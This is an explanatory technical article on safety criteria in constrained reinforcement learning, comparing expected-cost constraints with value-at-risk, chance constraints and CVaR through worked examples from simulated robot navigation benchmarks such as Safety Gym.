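# Worst-case and CVaR safety criteria in constrained reinforcement learning

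## Constrained reinforcement learning and how its safety is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical score, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, which measures harm. The agent must then earn as much reward as possible while keeping some measure of cost within a limit. Most work in the field uses the average cost per run, but an average can hide rare runs with very high cost, which is the main argument for worst-case criteria.

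### A robot with two signals

Yang's (2023) dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the set-up with a small robot on a flat map. The robot has to drive to a goal area, and the map also contains several circular hazard zones and a vase. At every time step, the robot's sensors measure the state, which is roughly its own motion and its distance to nearby objects. The policy, here a neural network, maps that state to an action, which sets how hard the robot pushes forwards and how much it turns. The simulator then moves the robot and returns the next state, a reward for progress towards the goal, and a cost. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise.

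An episode is one complete run, from a starting position to a time limit. The episode cost $C$ is the sum of the costs at each step, so if unsafe steps cost 1 and all others cost 0, $C$ is the number of unsafe steps. $C$ varies between episodes even when the policy is fixed, because the policy picks its actions partly at random and the simulator shuffles the map before each run. Any limit on $C$ therefore needs a rule for reducing its distribution to one number.

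A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward or cost $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so later ones count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a hazard 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of one the robot is entering now. A critic is a learned function that predicts the discounted sum of future rewards or costs from a given state and action, which lets the agent judge an action without playing the episode to its end. The discount is largely a convenience. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that it allows a single critic to be used for every time step.

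Constrained reinforcement learning keeps cost separate from reward instead of subtracting a penalty for each hazard. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) object to penalties because nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent drives through hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that a limit expresses this better than a penalty does. Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function, and that an error there produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward would. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but conjecture that they carry over between tasks better than rewards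 do. For example, a rule against striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

### The expected-cost constraint

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$. The problem is then

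$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le d,\qquad C=\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the mean over the episodes it might produce. The inequality is the expected-cost constraint. If $d$ is 25, the robot may spend up to 25 steps per episode in hazards on average, and the best policy is the one with the most reward among those that meet this constraint. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, though most experiments combine them into one.

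In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations, the strictest of which require a limit to hold with probability 1, over the whole episode or at every step. They count the expected-cost form among the most popular and give the mathematical reason that expected values add. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus a multiple of cost" equals the value of the reward plus that multiple of the value of the cost, so existing tools for reward work for cost with little change.

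One mismatch is easy to miss. The budget refers to a plain sum over the episode, while a critic normally predicts a discounted one. Yang and colleagues therefore convert the budget, using

$$\bar d=\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{d}{T_{\max}},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length. For 1,000-step episodes, $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=25$, the converted budget is about 2.5. The formula assumes that cost falls evenly over the episode. They concede that it does not, since the early steps often carry none, and treat the result as an approximation.

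### The adaptive weight on cost

Gradient-based training improves a single quantity and has no natural place for an inequality. Lagrangian relaxation gets round this by moving the constraint into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\kappa\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\kappa\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the mean total reward, $J_c$ is the mean episode cost and $\kappa$ is the safety weight. This is a game in the mathematical sense. One player chooses the policy and wants the expression high; the other chooses $\kappa$ and wants it low. If the policy exceeds the budget, the second player can push the expression down without limit by raising $\kappa$. If the policy is within the budget, the best the second player can do is set $\kappa$ to zero, or leave it alone when the mean sits exactly on the limit. So the first player does best by finding the policy with the most reward among those that respect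 the budget, which was the original problem.

In practice, training alternates between small updates to the policy and to $\kappa$. Suppose the robot averages 40 unsafe steps against a budget of 25. The excess of 15 is multiplied by a learning rate and added to $\kappa$. The next policy updates then give cost more weight, and the robot starts to drive around hazards. Once its average drops below 25, $\kappa$ shrinks and shortcuts through hazards start to become worthwhile again.

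That lag makes the average cost swing around the budget during training. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found that such swings are typical of Lagrangian methods and sensitive to tuning. A high learning rate for the weight makes them worse, while a low one delays safe behaviour. A controller borrowed from engineering, which reacts to the size, trend and accumulated history of the excess, reduced the swings. A policy may therefore meet its budget at the last check partly because of when training stopped.

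### SAC-Lagrangian and the usual baselines

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm for robots with continuous controls. It rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, which keeps it exploring. It also stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Reusing old data lets SAC learn from fewer steps in the environment, so it takes fewer dangerous steps while learning.

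SAC-Lagrangian joins SAC to the adaptive weight. Ha and colleagues developed it in 2020 for limits at each time step, and Yang and colleagues carry it over to the cost of a whole episode. It has two critics. The reward critic $Q_r$ predicts the reward to come, and the safety critic $Q_c$ predicts the cost to come. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\kappa\,Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

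An action scores well if its predicted reward is high and its predicted cost is low, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The $\beta$ term rewards varied behaviour, and $\beta$ also adapts to keep entropy above a chosen minimum. Yang and colleagues advise keeping that minimum low where safety matters, because a robot that acts at random near a hazard will sometimes enter it.

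The safety weight $\kappa$ rises when the safety critic's predicted cost $Q_c$ exceeds the converted budget $\bar d$ and falls when the prediction is lower. Errors in the critic therefore directly affect the weight. If the critic underestimates cost, $\kappa$ drops while the policy is still unsafe. The critic also predicts only the mean cost. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) keeps most of this design but changes what the safety critic estimates.

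Two older algorithms serve as the usual baselines, and both train only on fresh experience from the current policy. PPO-Lagrangian adds the adaptive weight to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that keeps each policy update small. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a small optimisation problem at each update to find the best nearby policy that, by a local approximation, stays within the budget. It carries no weight over from one update to the next. Its guarantee that every update will nearly satisfy the constraint depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

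### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Comparisons between these algorithms mostly use one family of simulated tasks, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which combines three robots with three tasks. The robots are the wheeled Car, the four-legged Doggo and Point, which moves in a plane. The tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the correct button and pushing a box to a target, and a new target appears after each success. Each combination has three levels, with no hazards at level 0, some at level 1 and many at level 2. This gives 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

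Hazards are circles on the ground that a robot can drive through. Vases move when touched, pillars stay fixed, and gremlins move on their own. In the standard experiments of Ray and colleagues, a step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens in it and 0 otherwise. Clipping the edge of a hazard therefore counts the same as hitting a gremlin, and doing both in one step still has a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, which allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps. This budget is an experimental setting that isn't based on any analysis of acceptable harm, and later papers have largely kept it.

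Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium as the successor to Safety Gym. They rebuilt the suite on a maintained version of its physics engine, added two robots, camera-only tasks and multi-agent tasks, and published a library of 16 algorithms with it. The new tasks also include speed limits for simulated walking robots, and these are easier than the navigation tasks. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% relative to plain PPO. Results varied widely on the navigation tasks, where the maps are reshuffled.

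Ray and colleagues recommend three scores. Mean return is the average total reward per episode. Mean episode cost is the average of $C$, the quantity that the budget limits. Cost rate is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps taken, and it measures the harm done during training. With 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to a budget of 25. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the budget below every agent that keeps it, and only then compare return and cost rate.

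Across the 18 constrained environments, with three training runs in each, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 24% of plain PPO's return and 2.6% of its excess over the budget. CPO averaged 78% of the return but 59% of the excess. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's remaining excess to approximation errors and noted that the result contradicted the original CPO paper, whose first author also co-wrote their study. Reducing the excess also lowered the Lagrangian methods' return, and on the Doggo tasks PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0.

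Such rankings depend a good deal on the code. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementations with OpenAI's older ones on the level-1 task in which the Point robot drives to a goal. PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.77 times the budget with the older code and 1.50 times with theirs, while CPO fell from 1.99 times the budget to 1.10. Each figure comes from ten evaluation rounds over a few training runs, which is weak evidence for a mean and even weaker evidence for how bad the worst episodes are.

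### Three averages

These scores average in three places. The most visible is mean episode cost, which averages over episodes. A mean of 25 can come from a policy that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode, or from one that spends 250 steps in hazards in one episode out of ten and none in the others.

For episodes of fixed length, $C$ also averages over the steps within an episode, since it equals the fraction of unsafe steps times 1,000. It is the same whether the robot touches 25 hazards for one step each or stays in one hazard for 25 consecutive steps. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists a limit on the total and a limit on the mean per step as separate constraints. The two differ when episodes can end early, because a short, mostly unsafe episode has a small total and a high mean. The paper's example of a cumulative limit is an electric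 car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The order in which the car uses its energy doesn't matter, only the total, but the harm from time inside a hazard may depend on whether the unsafe steps are consecutive.

Cost rate averages over all of training. If a run lasts ten million steps, the length that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, and 16% of steps are unsafe during the first million and 1% during the other nine, the total is 250,000 unsafe steps. The cost rate is then 0.025, the same as for a run that stayed at the budget throughout. Ray and colleagues warned that a long run could "average away" a bad start, and that a run with large swings in cost could score the same as a steady one, but they judged cost rate a good measure on balance.

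The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of episode cost is the mean cost of the costliest fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, rather than of all episodes. Using it does not change how cost is summed over steps or averaged over training.

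## What a mean over episodes hides

### Two policies with the same mean

Suppose two policies each have a cost budget of 25. The steady policy has a cost of 10 in every episode. The erratic policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten, so both average 10. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the erratic policy to show that a policy can be well within its budget on average while one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

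The Lagrangian update cannot distinguish the two policies because it depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget. That gap is $10-25=-15$ for both, so the safety weight $\kappa$ falls by the same amount. If this continues, $\kappa$ reaches zero and cost no longer affects training.

The safety critic works state by state and predicts a high cost in states that lead to a 100-step violation. While $\kappa$ is positive, the policy update pushes the policy away from those states. But the push is proportional to expected cost, so training gives equal weight to removing 100 unsafe steps from one episode and removing one unsafe step from each of 100 episodes. Either change lowers the mean over the 100 episodes by 1.

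### How optimisation produces a bad tail

If a steady policy earns a return of 20, an erratic one earns 21, and both meet the constraint on average cost, the erratic policy is preferred because its return is higher. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to SAC-Lagrangian. Risky behaviour often earns more reward, and a shortcut that goes well nine times out of ten has a low average cost, so the erratic policy can win even though the formula doesn't favour variance itself.

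The optimal policy can make cost vary between episodes even when the environment is deterministic. Suppose every episode starts with a choice between a long route, which always has a return of 10 and a cost of 0, and a shortcut, which always has a return of 20 and a cost of 100. With a budget of 25 on mean cost, the best policy takes the shortcut at random with probability 0.25. Its mean return is 12.5 and its mean cost is exactly 25, but about a quarter of episodes have a cost of 100.

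Coin tosses of this kind are a general feature of constrained problems. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one constraint, such a policy randomises between two actions in at most one state. As the fork shows, even one toss can decide the cost of a whole episode.

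A fixed safety weight can also fail to determine which route is better. At $\kappa=0.1$, the shortcut's extra reward of 10 exactly offsets its cost of 100, so both routes and every mixture of them score the same. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that even with the optimal multiplier, the highest-scoring policies can include some that do not solve the original problem.

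### What a mean limit does rule out

A limit on the mean still gives some protection against extreme episodes. Take any threshold $x>0$. Episode cost is at least $x$ in the episodes that reach the threshold and at least 0 in the rest, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \ge\ x\,P(C\ge x),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(C\ge x)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{x}\ \le\ \frac{d}{x}.$$

This is Markov's inequality, which requires only that costs are never negative. With $d=25$, at most one episode in four can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in ten can have a cost of 250 or more. At most one in forty can have a cost of 1,000, which means every step is unsafe in a 1,000-step episode.

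The mean alone supports no stronger bound than $d/x$ on the probability that an episode's cost reaches $x$, because a policy whose cost is $x$ with probability $d/x$ and zero otherwise attains that bound. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) describe a policy whose cost is zero in 95% of episodes and $L$ in the rest. It meets the budget whenever $0.05L\le d$, so with $d=25$, $L$ can be as high as 500.

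At $x=d$ the bound is 1, so a mean limit gives almost no information about how often episodes exceed the budget. Yang and colleagues give a two-step example. At each step the agent can either move, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean cost of 1.8 but exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes. These violations are frequent but small, each exceeding the budget by only 0.05.

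By the same arithmetic, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean. Trained policies can come close to that limit. In one of the WCSAC experiments, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 14.3 and a worst-tenth cost of 141.8. Tetteh and Fleming also found ratios of about ten in their 2026 tests.

These bounds concern the true mean, which must be estimated from a limited number of episodes. Ten test episodes of the erratic policy include no bad ones with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, in which case the estimated mean is 0. If the policy instead had a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 100, even 100 test episodes would include no bad ones 37% of the time.

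A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still limit only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy its algorithm runs during learning has an expected cost of at most $d$. As the paper notes, individual episodes can still exceed $d$.

### The case for the expected-cost constraint

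The mean has remained the standard choice largely because it makes the problem tractable. Expected cost obeys a Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the remainder:

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A critic can therefore learn from single stored transitions, without a record of the cost accumulated earlier in the episode.

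When states and actions are finite in number, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, each the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Mean reward and mean cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,\bar d,$$

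$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The second line balances the time spent in each state against the probability $\mu(s)$ of starting there and the arrivals from other states. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) builds on this formulation, which goes back to Altman. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ there. The resulting policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. Policies that use the whole history can do no better, because each has a stationary counterpart with the same values of $x(s,a)$.

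This convenience depends on allowing random choices. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every case. The post also notes that random choices can be hard to defend where people expect accountability.

The shares $x(s,a)$ also discard the tail of the cost distribution. Suppose there is only one state, and the robot acts safely or unsafely at each of 1,000 steps. Under the steady policy, it acts unsafely at ten random steps in every episode. Under the erratic policy, it acts unsafely at 100 random steps in one episode out of ten and at none in the others. Each step is unsafe with probability 1% under both policies, so their shares are identical and the linear programme cannot distinguish them. The stationary policy with the same shares is unsafe with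 probability 1% at every step, and its cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3. The theorem that memory brings no gain therefore applies to mean costs, not to their tails.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example in which the right action also depends on a branch that can no longer occur. The process enters one of two branches with equal probability. The first offers no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The second offers a choice between earning \$10 a step and earning \$20 a step but spending 10% of the time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of bad time is 12.5%. Choosing \$20 would bring it to 15%, so the agent has to take \$10, although an agent that started in the second branch could take \$20.

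Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, answer that the first branch uses part of the allowance and leaves 5% for the second. But they concede that this accounting can relax the limit unreasonably in unlikely states. For example, if 99% of episodes have zero cost, a mean budget of 25 allows the rest to average 2,500. A 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step cannot reach that total, so the constraint places no limit on the episodes where things have gone wrong.

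For some kinds of harm, the mean is still the right measure. If the cost is tyre wear across a fleet, only the total matters, and over 10,000 episodes the erratic policy has an expected total of 100,000 with a standard deviation of 3,000. The mean is also right when entering the failure state costs 1 and can happen at most once per episode. $C$ is then either 0 or 1, so its mean equals the probability of failure and determines its whole distribution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this equality between expected cost and failure probability.

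### Lowering the budget

A designer who worries about the tail can keep the expected-cost constraint and lower $d$. Setting $d$ to 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25, because that average is at most ten times the mean. But this limit also excludes the steady policy, which never costs more than 10, so the designer loses any extra reward that policy would have earned without making the tail safer.

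Tetteh and Fleming trained two simulated running robots with speed limits, using internal cost budgets of 25, 10 and 5. They then checked whether the cost of the worst tenth of 100 test episodes averaged at most 25. They compared the results with those of OQ-SAC, a method that penalises predicted tail cost.

| Robot | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,693 (budget 10) | none tail-safe | 2,868 |
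| Hopper | 1,000 (budget 5) | 1,319 (budget 5) | 877 |

*Highest return among tail-safe policies, with the internal budget that produced it.*

A lower budget can therefore work. With it, return was no lower than OQ-SAC's on Hopper, but 41% lower on HalfCheetah. The Lagrangian results come from one training run per setting, which is too few to show that the approach is reliable. In navigation tasks with many hazards, return collapsed under other ways of strengthening the constraint before the tail came within budget.

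Wachi and colleagues show that if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget below 1 on the mean cost therefore also limits the probability of any unsafe step. For example, a budget of 0.01 keeps at least 99% of episodes free of unsafe steps. A budget of zero requires every episode to have zero cost with probability 1, and they say this kind of constraint usually lowers reward.

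Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on mean cost is sufficient for, but not equivalent to, a limit on the probability of an unsafe episode. Consider a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. It meets a 1% limit on unsafe episodes, but its mean cost is 0.5. To meet a mean-cost budget of 0.01, it could enter the hazard in only one episode out of 5,000.

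Discounting weakens the guarantee further. Mestres and colleagues calculate how much for an algorithm that limits discounted cost from the start of the episode and converts the budget in the usual way, as if cost were spread evenly over time. For 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, their formula multiplies the bound on the probability by about 2,300, because unsafe steps late in the episode add very little to the discounted sum. A nominal 1% becomes a bound of 23, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the budget by the same factor, but this reduces reward further.

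### Charging more for severe events

The other remedy is to change the cost function. If hitting a moving object is far worse than clipping a hazard's edge, the function can assign it a cost of 50 instead of 1, and a budget of 25 then allows at most one such hit every two episodes on average. This works when the severity shows in a single step, but it doesn't help with the erratic policy, whose bad episodes consist of 100 unsafe steps, each no worse than an unsafe step under the steady policy.

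To separate the steady policy from the erratic one, a step's cost has to depend on the episode's running total. Suppose the first 25 unsafe steps in an episode cost 1 each and every later one costs 10. The steady policy still costs 10, but the erratic policy's bad episodes now cost $25+75\times10=775$, which raises its mean to 77.5 and puts it over the budget. However, the agent must now track the cost so far, because the current state alone no longer determines a step's cost. The designer also has to choose the threshold and the higher cost before training, which brings back the guesswork that Ray, Achiam and Amodei wanted to avoid by replacing penalties with limits.

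## Conditional value-at-risk and the criteria around it

Lowering the budget or assigning higher costs to severe events still leaves mean cost as the measure of a policy's safety. Tail criteria keep the cost function and budget but replace the mean with a measure that depends on the highest-cost episodes. Several such measures exist, and the same policy can score very differently under them.

### One policy, five criteria

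Suppose a policy has this cost distribution:

| Episode cost $C$ | 0 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | 80% | 12% | 6% | 2% |

Its mean cost is 7.6, well within a budget of 25. The tail criteria below use a tail fraction $\alpha$ of 0.1, so they concern the costliest tenth of episodes.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost level that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed:

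$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{x : P(C>x)\le\alpha\}.$$

Here 20% of episodes cost more than 0 and 8% cost more than 10, so VaR is 10. A chance constraint limits the probability of going over budget, $P(C>d)\le\alpha$. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that this is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. With $d=25$, the policy meets the constraint because only 8% of episodes go over budget, and it would still do so if the worst episodes cost 1,000 instead of 200. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects to chance constraints in general because the probability of a violation does not show how serious the violation is.

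Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The worst tenth here consists of the 2% that cost 200, the 6% that cost 40, and another 2% taken from the episodes that cost 10:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)=\frac{0.02\times 200+0.06\times 40+0.02\times 10}{0.1}=66.$$

An almost-sure limit requires $P(C\le d)=1$, so this policy would need a budget of 200. Wachi and colleagues also describe almost-sure limits on the cost of each step, where the threshold can change over time, like the speed limit along a road.

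The literal worst case is the highest cost of any outcome that the designer considers possible, however unlikely. If the table is complete, that is again 200. It is higher if the designer knows that real sensors fail but the simulator never includes a sensor failure. Minimax methods in reinforcement learning extend this idea to environments, and choose the policy whose worst performance across a family of environments is best.

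| Criterion | Requirement | Smallest budget this policy meets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | 7.6 |
| Chance constraint, or VaR limit | $P(C>d)\le 0.1$ | 10 |
| CVaR limit | mean of worst tenth $\le d$ | 66 |
| Almost-sure limit | $P(C\le d)=1$ | 200 |
| Literal worst case | $C\le d$ in every possible outcome | 200 or more |

CVaR is never below VaR or the mean, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint and the expected-cost constraint with the same $d$. VaR can be above or below the mean. The erratic policy discussed earlier incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others. Its mean cost is 10, and at $\alpha=0.1$ its VaR is zero and its CVaR is 100.

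The criteria also differ in how often they let the policy take a risk. At the fork described earlier, the shortcut earns 10 more than the long route but has a cost of 100. The expected-cost constraint with a budget of 25 lets the policy take the shortcut in 25% of episodes. The chance constraint allows 10%, the CVaR limit 2.5% and the almost-sure limit none. The corresponding mean returns are 12.5, 11, 10.25 and 10.

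A common variant of the chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this is a chance constraint with $d=0$, and the policy in the table has a total cost above 0 in 20% of episodes. The variant suits harms such as collisions, where even one is unacceptable. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints are hard to solve directly, so most earlier work relied on approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues have since developed an algorithm that handles such constraints and used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions.

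### Three formulas for CVaR

The integral form averages VaR over all tail fractions up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

For the policy in the table, $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ is 200 for $u$ below 0.02, 40 from there to 0.08, and 10 from 0.08 to 0.1. The area under these steps is 6.6, and dividing by 0.1 gives a CVaR of 66. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) derive this form in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, where expected shortfall is another common name for CVaR. They also prove that the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a sample converges to CVaR as the sample grows.

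Because CVaR is an integral, it changes smoothly with $\alpha$, while VaR can jump. If $\alpha$ drops from 0.08 to 0.079, the table's VaR rises from 10 to 40, but its CVaR rises only from 80 to about 80.5.

The word "conditional" can lead to a wrong calculation. Yang and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of $C$ given that $C$ is at least VaR, which is correct when cost has a continuous distribution. In the table, however, $C\ge 10$ covers 20% of episodes, with a mean of 38, and $C>10$ covers only 8%, with a mean of 80. The correct value is 66, the mean over that 8% plus just enough of the episodes at 10 to make up the worst 10%. WCSAC avoids this problem during training because its critic models cost as continuous. Safety Gym costs are whole numbers with many ties, though, so anyone who computes CVaR from test episodes should average exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$.

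The second formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and $(C-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. In the table, the expression is 76 at $\eta=0$, 66 at $\eta=10$ and 72 at $\eta=40$. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by $P(C>\eta)/\alpha$ times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes cost more than $\eta$. The minimum is at VaR, so minimizing the expression also gives VaR.

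This formula rewrites a tail quantity as an ordinary expectation with one extra variable, $\eta$, so an algorithm can adjust $\eta$ and the policy together without knowing VaR in advance. It also makes a limit $d$ easy to certify, because a single $\eta$ at which the expression is at most $d$ proves that CVaR is at most $d$. In reinforcement learning, however, the excess over $\eta$ depends on the episode's total cost, so the agent may need to remember the cost so far.

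Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the formula for continuous losses. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses. Replacing the term $(C-\eta)^+/\alpha$ with other penalties gives a wider family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use this family in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*.

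Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that if a portfolio's losses are normally distributed and the required expected return is a binding constraint, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5. The choice of criterion matters for distributions far from normal, such as an episode cost that is usually zero and occasionally in the hundreds.

The dual form expresses CVaR as the worst mean that results from changing the probabilities within a limit:

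$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}[Q\,C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le Q\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[Q]=1.$$

$Q$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. With $\alpha=0.1$, each factor is at most ten, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The mean is highest when the 2% at cost 200 becomes 20%, the 6% at cost 40 becomes 60%, and the remaining 20% goes to cost 10. That mean is $40+24+2=66$.

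A CVaR limit therefore gives some protection against a simulator with the wrong probabilities. If no episode is more than ten times as likely in the real world as in the simulator, the real mean cost is at most the simulated CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$. This bound doesn't cover events that never happen in the simulator, because ten times a probability of zero is still zero. The factor of ten also applies to whole episodes, so small errors at each step compound. If each step of a 1,000-step episode is 0.23% more likely than in the simulator, the whole episode is about ten times as likely.

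Rockafellar shows that the mean and the almost-sure maximum have the same form, with different limits on $Q$: it must be 1 everywhere for the mean and has no upper limit for the maximum. CVaR lies between the two. It equals the mean at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. When the measure scores costs, a cost that is never higher than another should not get a higher score (monotonicity). Adding a fixed amount to every outcome should add that amount to the score (translation invariance), and doubling every cost should double the score (positive homogeneity). The score of the sum of two costs should be no more than the sum of their scores (subadditivity).

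CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because it can violate subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two bonds that never default together. The same numbers apply to a robot that spends 100 steps in a hazard zone in 6% of episodes and 100 steps pushing vases in a different 6%. At $\alpha=0.1$, each cost has a VaR of zero, because fewer than 10% of episodes incur it. The total cost is 100 in 12% of episodes, so its VaR is 100, which exceeds the sum of the two separate VaRs. The CVaR is 60 for each cost and 100 for the total, which is below $60+60$. The conditional mean that Yang and colleagues use to define CVaR also violates subadditivity here, because it is 6 for each cost and 100 for the total.

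This matters when a designer sets separate budgets for separate kinds of harm. If the CVaR of each harm stays within its budget, the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the budgets. With VaR, every harm can have a VaR of zero while the VaR of the total is far over any reasonable budget.

Adding a fixed number of standard deviations to the mean is another popular way to build in a safety margin, but Rockafellar notes that this measure is not monotone. For example, suppose a policy always has a cost of 10, and a change reduces the cost to zero in one episode in ten. The new policy is never worse and sometimes better, yet with a margin of three standard deviations, its score rises from 10 to $9+3\times 3=18$. The first version of WCSAC estimates CVaR with a formula of this kind, which is exact only if cost is normally distributed.

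Tasche (2002) reports in *Expected shortfall and beyond* that CVaR is the smallest coherent risk measure that depends only on the probability distribution and is never below VaR. It is therefore the least conservative measure of this kind that a designer can use to guarantee a chance constraint.

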